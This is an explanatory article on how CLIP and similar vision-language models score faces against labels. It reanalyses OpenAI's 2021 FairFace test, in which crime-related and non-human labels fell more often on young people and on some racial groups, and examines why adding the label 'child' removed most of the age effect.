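# Crime associations with images of young people in CLIP and similar vision-language models

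## How does CLIP match a picture with a word?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that scores how well any picture matches any short text. OpenAI released it in 2021. Users choose the text, so the same model can sort holiday photographs into "beach" and "mountain", or faces into "teacher" and "criminal". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model and reported that, in a test on face photographs, it gave crime-related labels such as "thief" to people under 20 more often than to adults. The under-20 group includes babies and small children as well as teenagers.

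How much such a result means depends on how the model scores a face against a word and how a list of scores becomes a label.

### Two encoders, one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Each embedding is like an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Pictures and phrases share that space, so one can measure the angle between the arrows for a photograph and a phrase. The cosine of that angle, called the cosine similarity, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

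OpenAI trained eight versions of CLIP with different image encoders. Three of them are Vision Transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them as a sequence. In names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, B or L gives the size of the network (base or large) and the number is the width of a patch in pixels, so ViT-L/14 is a larger network than ViT-B/32 and uses smaller patches. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a short companion paper from OpenAI, names ViT-L/14 as the version used in the crime-label test.

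### The training task

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web, using the text that accompanied each one instead of labels made by hand. They collected the pictures using a list of 500,000 search terms, built up from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs of picture and text per term. They describe the pairs as unfiltered and uncurated, and say that CLIP models learn many social biases from them. OpenAI published the trained models but not the training data.

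CLIP's training uses batches of $N$ pictures with their $N$ captions. Each batch has $N^2$ possible pairings of a picture with a caption, and only $N$ of them are right. The model is trained to give each picture its highest score with its own caption, and each caption its highest score with its own picture. OpenAI used $N$ = 32,768, so every batch held more than a billion wrong pairings.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, has one half for pictures and one for captions:

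$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}\right)$$

In the first line, $s_{ii}$ is the score of picture $i$ with its own caption, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the captions in the batch. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right caption. If that share is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the picture adds nothing to the loss; the smaller the share, the larger the penalty. The second line does the same for each caption, with the sum running over pictures. This is usually called a symmetric contrastive loss. It is symmetric because it averages the two directions, and contrastive because it falls when mismatched arrows move apart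 as well as when matched ones move together.

The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature. Cosine similarities lie in a narrow range, and dividing by a small $\tau$ stretches the differences between them. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

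CLIP's training loss depends only on which text came with which picture, not on whether the text is true, fair or even about what the picture shows. If the word "criminal" appeared online with certain kinds of faces, training would make CLIP match the word more closely with those faces.

OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private, so outsiders who want to trace an association back to its source mostly work with openly released models built like CLIP, such as the OpenCLIP family. Many OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B, public collections of 400 million and about 2 billion web images with captions. CLIP and these open models are all contrastive vision-language models.

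### From similarity to a label

The trained model only scores pairs. To make it sort pictures into categories, Radford and colleagues reuse the training task, with labels in place of captions:

1. Write down the labels. The full list is the label set.
2. Put each label into a phrase, by default "A photo of a {label}."
3. Run each phrase through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder.
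4. Take the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the picture and each phrase $k$.
5. Turn the similarities into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = \exp(s_k/\tau) / \sum_m \exp(s_m/\tau)$, where the sum runs over the whole label set.
6. Keep the label with the highest probability.

This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example pictures for the labels. It works well on ordinary objects. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

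The phrase around the word matters because web captions are seldom a single word, and because a word on its own can be ambiguous. In a set of pet photographs, "boxer" means a dog, but the word alone doesn't give the text encoder that context. Using the default phrase raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%, and averaging over 80 different phrases added another 3.5%. Small changes in wording therefore change results, including those for "criminal".

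Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1 however badly every label fits, which is harmless for cats and dogs but troublesome for people. In an invented example, a face has a similarity of 0.20 with "a photo of a criminal" and 0.19 with the only other label. With the temperature at its cap, "criminal" gets a probability of 73%. If both similarities were 0.10 lower, it would still get 73%, because only the gap between them counts. If a third label with a similarity of 0.24 were added to the original two, the probability of "criminal" would drop below 2%, although neither the photograph nor its similarity with the word would have changed.

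CLIP has to choose from the list of labels it is given, which includes "none of these" only if the user adds it. Radford and colleagues count this forced choice among CLIP's limitations and contrast it with captioning systems, which could produce a description that nobody had listed. CLIP also returns an answer for labels that no photograph of a face could justify. Radford and colleagues write that any developer can define a class and "the model will provide some result". They give the example of a user who has CLIP pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store, a task for which they say AI may be unfit. They informally call the choice and definition of labels "class design".

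This makes the sentence "CLIP associates this teenager with crime" ambiguous. It may mean that the photograph has a higher cosine similarity with crime words than other people's photographs do. That similarity depends on the two encoders and doesn't change with the other labels on the list. It may also mean that a crime label came top in a forced choice, which depends on the competing labels too. In ordinary speech, it would mean that the model believes the teenager has committed a crime. Researchers can measure similarities and forced choices, but they have no measurement of a belief, and neither the training task nor the scoring procedure requires the model to have one.

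### CLIP-style encoders in 2026

OpenAI's original models are five years old, but the design is still in everyday use. Immich's *Searching*, a manual page for a photo library that people host themselves, lists OpenAI's CLIP models alongside ones trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B and SigLIP 2, a newer family from Google. On English queries, it gives OpenAI's ViT-L/14 a recall (how often the right picture appears among the first results) of 73.0%, compared with 80.8% for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B and 86.0% for the best SigLIP 2 model. Immich packages at least some of its models from OpenCLIP.

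SigLIP keeps CLIP's two encoders and shared space but changes the loss. According to *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026), it replaces the softmax with a sigmoid function, so that training treats each pairing of a picture and a caption as a match or a mismatch independently of the others in the batch. Google also trained SigLIP on different data. A finding about OpenAI's CLIP is therefore only a reason to test SigLIP for the same thing.

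Some of these products search for people. NVIDIA's *SigLIP 2 object search model* (2026), released in March for commercial use, finds images from a text query and also does re-identification, recognising the same person or object in another image. NVIDIA fine-tuned it on about 50,000 images of 6,668 people. NVIDIA's *Visual Search* documents another tool, which retrieves video clips in nearly the way described above. The tool wraps the query in "a photo of {text}", embeds it with SigLIP 2 and ranks the clips by cosine similarity. This kind of ranking puts some clip first for any query, including "a criminal".

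Frigate, a security-camera program, lets owners search their footage by text with a CLIP model from Jina AI. According to Frigate's *Semantic Search*, however, the software will not send an automatic alert when a camera image matches a written description, because CLIP "can confuse similar images and give inconsistent scores". The scores for relevant and irrelevant images are often too close together for any cutoff to separate them. Bad matches are less of a problem in a search than in an automatic alert, because the person browsing the results can skip them.

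Most language models that accept images use a separately trained image encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* by Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026). LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, uses CLIP's ViT-L/14, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). This is the same encoder size that OpenAI used in its crime-label test. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL started from the published SigLIP 2 weights, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. But a chat model built on such an encoder writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so a crime-label result for the encoder does not by itself predict what the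 chat model will write about a face.

Some newer models are moving away from this design. *Penguin-VL* (2026) builds its image encoder out of a text-only language model. Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling have no separate image encoder and feed lightly processed patches of pixels straight into the language model. This change may be smaller than it looks, because Harwath and colleagues found that roughly the first 12 of Gemma-4 12B's 48 layers behave much as a separate encoder would.

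### The faces and the harm

To compare age groups, OpenAI used face images labeled by age from the FairFace dataset. Kärkkäinen and Joo, in *FairFace* (2019), built the dataset because existing collections consisted mostly of white faces. It holds 108,501 face images, most of them from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs, and the rest from sources such as Twitter and online newspapers. Each image is labeled by gender, age and one of seven race categories. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) lists the nine age bands: 0–2, 3–9, 10–19, then one for each decade up to 60–69, and 70 and over. Researchers still use the dataset but don't always keep its age bands. For instance, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of bias in newer models, merges everyone from 0 to 19 into a single "young" group,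 which doesn't separate teenagers from younger children.

The ages in FairFace are guesses about how old somebody looks to strangers. Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each face to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, they asked three more people, and dropped the image if those disagreed as well. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the images where its prediction differed from the workers' label. Even the classifier they trained on these labels picks the labelled band for only about 60% of faces, which suggests that neighbouring bands are hard to tell apart. The 10–19 band is also wide, running from primary-school children to legal adults.

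CLIP may also have been trained on some of FairFace's test photographs and their captions, because its training data include a filtered part of the Flickr collection that FairFace draws on. This probably matters little. Radford and colleagues checked another test set drawn from that collection, found that 21.5% of it overlapped with the training data, and estimated that the overlap had raised accuracy by 0.2%. However, that test set measured how well CLIP guesses where a photograph was taken, not how it labels people.

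OpenAI's researchers ran 10,000 FairFace images through the zero-shot procedure to see whether insulting labels fall more heavily on some demographic groups than on others. FairFace has no information about anyone's conduct, so they counted every crime label as a misclassification. They were studying denigration harm, a term they take from the scholar Kate Crawford. Agarwal and colleagues define it as "offensive or disparaging outputs by the model". It is a type of representational harm, which lies in how a system portrays people. Even a single insulting label does this kind of harm, whether or not anyone loses a job or gets stopped by the police as a result.

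## What did OpenAI's 2021 test find about young faces and crime labels?

CLIP gave a crime-related label to about 18% of images of people under 20, compared with about 12% of images of people aged 20 to 60. Radford and colleagues reported this in March 2021, and Agarwal and colleagues reported it again in August with the same figures and mostly the same wording. Both papers describe the same experiment, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

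### The labels on offer

The researchers gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace images and 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined race and gender, one for men and one for women in each of FairFace's seven race categories. Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three were crime-related ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). A group's crime-label rate is the share of its images whose top label was crime-related.

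Kärkkäinen and Joo mention an earlier incident in which Google Photos labelled African American faces as gorillas, and note that companies often respond to such cases by dropping the sensitive category. CLIP has no fixed categories to drop, because users supply their own.

No label on the list described a child or gave an age, so CLIP could only give a photograph of a toddler a label for an adult's race and gender, an animal or a crime.

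Random choice among these 21 labels would give a crime label 14% of the time and a non-human label 19% of the time. CLIP's crime-label rate ranged from 1.3% to 24.9% depending on race, so it was not choosing at random. But with so few labels, the overall rate is less informative than the differences between groups.

### Gender and race

CLIP chose a crime label for 16.5% of male images and 9.8% of female ones. In a separate test in the same papers, the researchers ran photographs of members of the US Congress through CLIP and counted every label with a probability above 0.5%, instead of only the top one. At that threshold, labels such as "prisoner" and "mobster" began to appear for men, and "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women.

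The differences by race were larger:

| FairFace race category | Crime-related label (%) | Non-human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Black faces ranked fourth for crime labels, but they drew the most non-human labels by a wide margin. Readers can easily come away with the wrong impression that Black faces also drew the most crime labels, because the non-human result is the only race result that either paper states in its text. For the crime labels, both papers refer the reader to the table. The gap of 8.5 percentage points between White and Black faces is too large to be chance, with well over a thousand images in each group. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) later found that OpenCLIP models labelled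 Black people "criminal" more often as their training datasets grew. That study used different photographs and different models, so its result should not be used to interpret OpenAI's test.

Poorly matching "White" labels may explain part of the high rate for White faces, because a crime label would then be more likely to score highest. Neither paper tested this explanation, but when Radford and colleagues tested how well zero-shot CLIP recognises race, it was right for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of faces in the other six groups combined. If the explanation is right, the race ranking partly reflects how well each race label works, and not only how strongly CLIP connects each group with crime.

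### The age table adds two kinds of label together

The papers give the crime-label rate for only three age ranges: about 18% for ages 0 to 20, about 12% for ages 20 to 60, and 0% for people over 70. They give no crime-only figure for people in their sixties. Both papers also print a table with all nine FairFace age bands, but that table counts crime-related and non-human labels together:

| Age band | Crime-related or non-human label (%) |
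|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3 |
| 3–9 | 35.0 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 |

Both papers give the same numbers for this table and for the race table. The next section covers this table's second row, which reports a rerun with the label "child" added.

The first row counts both crime-related and non-human labels, so it is not a rate for crime labels alone. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 18% of people under 20 and a non-human label to 14%, for a total of 32%. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, reports nearly the same total, with 32.3% of images of people aged 0 to 20 falling into an "egregious category" that includes both "criminal" and "animal".

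Most of the difference between adults and young people in this table comes from the non-human (animal) labels. CLIP gave 4.9% of all images a non-human label. People under 20 make up about a quarter of FairFace, and 14% of them got such a label, so the rate for everyone older is about 2%. Young people were about seven times as likely as adults to get a non-human label, but only one and a half times as likely to get a crime label. They received about 70% of all the non-human labels and about a third of the crime labels.

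Excluding the over-70s, the combined rate is lowest among adults in their thirties and rises again for people in their forties and fifties, so it doesn't decline steadily with age.

### There is no crime-label rate for teenagers

FairFace's 10–19 age band is the closest the test comes to a group of teenagers. The papers give a combined rate of 29.5% for this band, without a separate rate for crime labels. The 18% figure counts only crime labels, but it covers everyone under 20.

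*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* lists 10,954 images in FairFace's test split, including 1,555 of people aged 0 to 9 and 1,181 of people aged 10 to 19. OpenAI's papers don't identify the 10,000 FairFace images used in its test, but the much larger training split has almost the same age mix. A sample of 10,000 from either split would therefore include about 1,420 children under 10 and 1,080 people aged 10 to 19.

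With those counts, CLIP gave crime labels to about 450 people under 20 and non-human labels to about 350. About 320 of these roughly 800 images show teenagers, and about 490 show younger children. The published figures are consistent with any crime-label rate for teenagers from zero to 29.5%. The rate would be zero if all 450 crime labels went to younger children, and 29.5% if all 320 of these teenagers received one.

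Neither extreme is likely. If teenagers' labels split between crime and animals in the same proportion as those of everyone under 20, their crime-label rate would be about 17%. But that proportion may well change with age. If CLIP mistakes babies for animals more often than it does seventeen-year-olds, for example, the teenage crime-label rate would be higher than 17%. The claim that CLIP links teenagers with crime is therefore a guess, because OpenAI published only an average for everyone under 20.

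### Could the gap be chance?

The papers give confidence intervals for two of the non-human rates but for none of the crime-label rates. FairFace's counts are enough for an estimate. In a sample of 10,000, about 2,500 people would be under 20 and about 7,100 would be aged 20 to 59. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates, which measures how far the difference would typically move from one random sample of photographs to the next, is

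$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{2500} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{7100}} \approx 0.0086$$

or 0.86 percentage points. The observed gap of 6 points is about seven times that, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.3 to 7.7 points. Chance in the selection of photographs is not a plausible explanation.

The estimate assumes that the sample has FairFace's usual proportions. The papers' confidence interval for the non-human rate among Black faces supports this assumption. It runs from 12.6% to 16.4%, about the width expected from 1,300 to 1,400 images, and a proportional sample would have about 1,420 Black faces.

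A more serious worry is that the age groups may differ in other ways, such as racial makeup. FairFace is roughly balanced by race overall, but not within every age band. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted the training images for each combination of race, age and gender. The counts ranged from 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70 to 2,972 of White women in their twenties. If the under-20 group had more White or Indian faces than the adult group, that alone would raise its crime-label rate.

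For race mix to explain the whole 6-point gap, White faces would have to replace East Asian ones in about a quarter of the under-20 group, which would be a large imbalance. Gender can explain even less. The male and female rates are only 6.7 points apart, so the young group would have to be almost entirely male and the adults almost entirely female. Race mix may therefore account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. A table of crime-label rates by age within each race would show how much, but neither paper has one.

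The standard error also covers only variation from the choice of photographs, not from the choice of words for "criminal", the list of competing labels or the version of CLIP.

### The published figures don't quite agree

Every image in the test has an age, a gender and a race, so the crime-label rates for each of these should average out to the same overall rate. Weighted by the number of images in each group of FairFace's test split, they give:

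| Published figures | Overall crime-label rate they imply (%) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 13.3 |
| Age | 13.0 to 13.5 |
| Race | 15.0 |

The age row is a range because the figure for people in their sixties is missing. The gender and age results agree, but the race result is more than 1.5 points higher, a difference of over 150 images in 10,000. Rounding is too small to explain this gap. An unusual sample is also an unlikely explanation, since the gender figures would give 15% only if more than three quarters of the faces were male, compared with 53% in FairFace's test split.

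The age table's nine combined rates average about 20.2%. Subtracting the 4.9% of images given non-human labels leaves 15.3% for crime, which is consistent with the race table. The gender and age figures in the text imply a lower rate, perhaps because the text and the tables come from different runs or from slightly different wordings of the labels. The papers don't mention any discrepancy.

The paper's text and table disagree about adults, which changes the comparison with young people. For people under 20, the text's rates of 18% for crime labels and 14% for non-human labels roughly match the table's combined rate of 32.3%. For ages 20 to 59, the table's combined rate averages about 16%. Non-human labels account for only about 2 points of that, which leaves a crime-label rate of about 14% instead of the text's 12%. The gap between young people and adults would then be 4 points instead of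 6. That is still more than four times its standard error, so CLIP did give crime labels to under-20s more often than to adults in this test, but the size of the difference is less certain than the text's figures suggest.

### How much is the 0% over 70 worth?

Krug and Stober count 842 people over 70 among FairFace's 86,744 training images, or about 1%, so OpenAI's sample probably had around 100. If CLIP gave none of 100 people a crime label, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A true rate of 12%, the figure for younger adults, would be very unlikely to produce no cases.

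The 0% figure for old people is too uncertain to support a claim that crime labels disappear with age. On its own, it would be decent evidence that CLIP rarely gives old people crime labels, but it is hard to reconcile with the age table, in which 10.4% of people over 70 got a crime-related or non-human label. If none of those labels was for a crime, CLIP must have labelled about one in ten of the over-70s as an animal or an ape, roughly five times the rate for adults in general. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the 0% is an error or came from a separate run.

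### What the papers leave out

OpenAI did not publish the exact prompts. Readers know the seven added labels and the categories behind the other fourteen, but not whether CLIP was given "a photo of a criminal" or just "criminal", or whether the label for White men was "white man" or "White male". The papers also don't give separate rates for "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", which differ a good deal in meaning. CLIP could choose "suspicious person" for a blurred or badly lit face without linking it to a specific crime. FairFace includes faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels, so poor image quality may well have affected the results.

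The test is hard to repeat because the original prompts are missing. *CLIP FairFace Classification*, an online note about reproducing OpenAI's FairFace results, uses invented prompts such as "a photo of a white man". It covers gender recognition, not the crime labels. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 and these prompts, average accuracy was 95.1%, against the 97.0% that OpenAI reported, and accuracy for Black faces was 93.2%, against 96.7%. The note doesn't establish that the prompts caused the difference. But telling men from women is easy for CLIP, while "suspicious person" has no clear visual meaning, so different prompts could easily change how often CLIP assigns that label by more than two or three percentage points.

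OpenAI's researchers call the analysis preliminary, write that the experiments "are not comprehensive", and warn that the results can change with the choice and wording of the labels. They also say that using FairFace's categories does not mean they endorse classifying people by race, age or gender.

### How others reported it

The announcement post brought the age result to a wide audience but gave only the combined figure of 32.3%, so people who read only the post could not tell how much of it concerned crime.

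VentureBeat covered the Agarwal paper and correctly reported the crime-label rates by age and gender. The article warned that biased anti-shoplifting cameras could misidentify darker-skinned people more often, but its text did not mention that White faces had the highest crime-label rate in this test. It also did not mention the rerun with "child", which the researchers treated as a main lesson of the experiment.

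In the test, 14% of the images of Black people got a non-human label. Biometric Update's *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model*, which was based on VentureBeat's report, misstated this as Black people making up roughly 14% of the images with non-human labels. Their share of all the non-human labels was about 40%, as estimated from the race table and FairFace's counts.

Researchers have cited the test mostly for its race and gender results. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how filtering web data with CLIP affects different groups of people, correctly cites it for the non-human labels given to Black faces and doesn't mention age. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) borrowed the method, using the same three crime labels to test the effect of drawing a circle around a person in a photograph. The other labels were neutral ("man", "woman" and "person") or positive,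 such as "honest man". The circle made crime labels significantly more common with every Vision Transformer encoder the researchers tried. They suspect that CLIP's training data included police footage and missing-person notices with circles drawn around people.

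## Why did adding the label "child" remove most of the effect?

OpenAI's researchers ran the test a second time with one more label, "child". The share of people under 20 who got a crime-related or non-human label fell from 32.3% to 8.7%, according to OpenAI's announcement, while the results for adults hardly changed. Radford and colleagues list both runs by age band:

| Age band | Original labels (%) | With "child" added (%) |
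|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3 | 2.3 |
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |

The table again combines crime-related and non-human labels, so it doesn't show how far each kind fell. It does show that with "child" on the list, at most 8.7% of people under 20 got a crime-related label, compared with about 18% before. The rate for adults was about 12% to 14% and can't have fallen by much, so the under-20 group as a whole went from being more likely than adults to get a crime-related label to being less likely.

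Adding the label helped teenagers less than younger children. The share of teenagers given a crime-related or non-human label halved, which put them level with people in their twenties and below people in their forties and fifties. For children aged 3 to 9, the share fell by almost nine tenths. In a sample of 10,000 images with FairFace's usual age mix, about 215 people under 20 would still have got one of these labels, about 160 of them teenagers. Teenagers made up about 40% of the affected young people before the label was added and about three quarters afterward.

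Even the tie between teenagers and people in their twenties is partly a product of the method. CLIP keeps only the top label for each picture, so adding a label can only take pictures away from the existing ones. If both runs used the same pictures and prompts, every picture that lost a crime-related or non-human label became a "child". In that case, CLIP labelled at least 14.8% of teenagers "child", and the combined rate of crime-related and non-human labels among the other teenagers was at least 17%. That rate would be 24.5% if CLIP had labelled 40% of all teenagers "child", but neither paper gives the actual share. For people in their twenties, the same calculation gives a rate of at least 15.2%, which is probably close to the true figure because few adults look like children. Teenagers whom CLIP didn't label "child" may therefore still have received crime-related or non-human labels more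 often than young adults.

### A worked example

Take an invented photograph of a teenage boy, with a cosine similarity of 0.215 with "man", 0.220 with "criminal" and 0.222 with "child". OpenAI's published code multiplies similarities by 100 before applying softmax, which gives 21.5, 22.0 and 22.2. If the list contains only "man" and "criminal", the probability of "criminal" is

$$\frac{e^{22.0}}{e^{21.5}+e^{22.0}} \approx 0.62$$

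With "child" on the list as well, it is

$$\frac{e^{22.0}}{e^{21.5}+e^{22.0}+e^{22.2}} \approx 0.35$$

and "child" wins with 43%. The boy's similarity with "criminal" is 0.220 both times, and "criminal" remains 1.65 times as probable as "man", because the new label takes probability from both in equal proportion. It changes the winner, but CLIP still prefers "criminal" to "man" for this picture.

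The three similarities are close together, which is normal for faces. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, used an image generator to blend photographs of Black, Asian and Latino volunteers step by step into photographs of White ones. Within each series of 21,000 images, the similarity with "a photo of a person" had a standard deviation of only 0.006 to 0.008. Ordinary objects are much easier to tell apart. In a demonstration that comes with OpenAI's code, CLIP gives "a diagram" a probability of 99.3% and "a dog" 0.4%, which corresponds to a difference in similarity of about 0.055. When the similarities for all the labels are within 0.01 of each other, a new label can easily have the highest.

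### Missing label or real association?

Two explanations fit the rerun. One is that the original list had no good label for a young face, so even a weak match with "criminal" was enough to win. The other is that young faces really do lie closer to "criminal" than adult faces do, and "child" merely outscores it. More invented numbers show why the rerun can't tell these apart:

| Picture | "man" | "criminal" | "child" | Top label without "child" | Top label with "child" |
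|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.222 | criminal | child |
| Adult, if only a label was missing | 0.222 | 0.220 | 0.205 | man | man |
| Adult, if young faces lie closer to "criminal" | 0.215 | 0.212 | 0.205 | man | man |

Both adults get the same labels in both runs, but the first adult is exactly as close to "criminal" as the teenager is, and the second is further away.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's original list lacked a suitable label for young children. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model than the one in OpenAI's test, on 86,744 FairFace images. They compared the scores for "a photo of a person" with those for phrases that also name an age, a gender or a race. A phrase naming an age scored higher than the plain phrase for at least 99% of children under 10, compared with about half of people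 in their twenties. Apart from animals and crimes, OpenAI's original list had only gendered labels, and Wolfe and Caliskan found that gender phrases fitted young children badly. At ages 3 to 9, the plain phrase scored higher than both gender phrases for 59.0% of boys and 38.1% of girls.

The evidence is weaker for teenagers, because gender phrases fit them about as well as they fit adults. The plain phrase matched better than the gender phrases for 31.1% of teenage boys and 13.3% of teenage girls, close to the figures for all ages (26.7% and 15.2%). But age still mattered, since an age phrase matched better than the plain one for 88% of teenage boys and 79% of teenage girls. Many teenagers therefore probably also lacked the label that fit them best, though that label was not necessarily "child".

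Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar the pictures in each age band are to one another. The average cosine similarity between two pictures was 0.692 at ages 0 to 2, 0.669 at 3 to 9, 0.611 at 10 to 19 and about 0.574 for adults from 20 to 59. CLIP places pictures of young children fairly close together, so one label can be the best match for nearly all of them. Pictures of teenagers are more spread out, which may be why "child" matched only some of them.

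However, the missing "child" label doesn't explain why crime labels scored highest. For about 18% of young people, a crime label scored higher than every race-and-gender label. Adults had labels that described them, but 14% to 19% of those aged 20 to 69 still got a crime-related or non-human label. Something about the crime labels made them tend to score high for faces of any age.

The word "person" may be part of the reason. "Suspicious person" is the only label OpenAI published that contains it, and "person" fits many young boys better than a gender phrase does. Unless the prompts for the other labels also used the word, some young faces may have matched "suspicious person" more because of "person" than because of "suspicious". This is a guess that only separate counts for the three crime labels could test.

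### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test is to compare the similarities themselves. If young faces lie closer to "criminal", the difference should show up before any other label competes. A baseline is necessary, because some faces match every description of a person better than others do. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, subtract the similarity with a neutral phrase:

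$$\Delta = \cos(i, t_d) - \cos(i, t_0)$$

Here $i$ is the picture, $t_d$ is a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person", and $t_0$ is the same phrase without the adjective. A higher $\Delta$ for "criminal" in teenagers than in adults would support a real association. Hausladen and colleagues studied traits such as warmth and competence instead of crime, and they excluded everyone under 20 from their real photographs, so their results don't answer the question.

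Their experiment also shows that such a comparison could easily mislead. They used artificial faces in which they could vary age, race, gender, smiling, lighting and pose separately. Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The age patterns they found for Black women in the artificial faces did not appear in FairFace, which does not control for smiling, lighting or pose. If the teenagers in FairFace smile less than the adults, for example, a higher score for "criminal" might have little to do with age.

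Adding a "teenager" label, as some later studies did, would test whether a missing label explains the 14.7% that remained. If the rate stayed the same with that label available, a real association would be more likely. A fall would be harder to interpret, because any label that matches an image well enough can score higher than "criminal" without reducing the image's similarity to "criminal".

A neutral label such as "person" would give every age group the same alternative. If the age gap then disappeared, a missing label would be the better explanation. Neutral labels don't always prevent harmful results, though. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a study that gave CLIP and a related model, BLIP2, a label set including 1,000 everyday categories as well as "people" and "face". The models were still four to seven times as likely to give harmful labels to people with darker skin. The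 study compared skin tones, not ages, and CLIP's most common harmful labels were primates, so it has little bearing on teenagers and crime.

Another check is to reword the labels, since a real association with crime should remain when "burglar" replaces "thief". Wolfe and colleagues found that near-synonyms can get very different scores. When the only labels were "Black" and "White", CLIP chose "Black" for 53.8% of the men's faces that were halfway between the two. When the researchers added "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race", the intermediate faces matched "mixed race" best on average, while "multiracial" scored lower than even "White".

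In that experiment, the similarity score for "mixed race" was higher the closer the face was to the Black original. It should have peaked halfway through the series if CLIP had recognised a mixture. A new label can therefore get the highest score without CLIP having recognised what the label describes, and this may be true of "child" for some of the teenagers.

### White faces may have lacked a good label too

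Later research supports the idea that the "White" labels matched White faces poorly, which raised the rate at which CLIP gave those faces crime labels. This is still an inference because the research used other tests of CLIP.

Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP matched 47.9% of White faces more closely with "a photo of a person" than with any of seven phrases that named a race. The figure was under 17% for Middle Eastern faces and 5.0% or less for the other five groups. CLIP thus treats White as the default for "person", perhaps because people who write captions seldom mention that somebody is White. As a man's face changed from Black to White in the blended images, its similarity with "Black" fell, but its similarity with "White" hardly changed. Across the six blended series, scores for "White" correlated with scores for "person" at 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the other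 race labels.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, also has this default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the model responds to "a person" with pictures that most resemble light-skinned Western men. The training data may be one source of the default. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that an automatic labelling system classified about 28% of the people it detected in that dataset as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, and left more than half of them unclassified.

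OpenAI's list had no "person" label, so for a White man's face CLIP had to rely on a label that scores about the same for most faces. For an East Asian man's face, it had a label that fits him much better than it fits other people. CLIP would then choose crime labels more often for White faces and rarely for East Asian ones, 1.3% of which received a crime label.

Indian faces don't fit this explanation. They seem to have had a good race label, since "person" scored higher than the race phrases for fewer than 1.5% of them, yet their crime-label rate was 24.4%, almost as high as that of White faces. A weak "White" label may explain much of the rate for White faces, but it can't explain the whole ranking by race.

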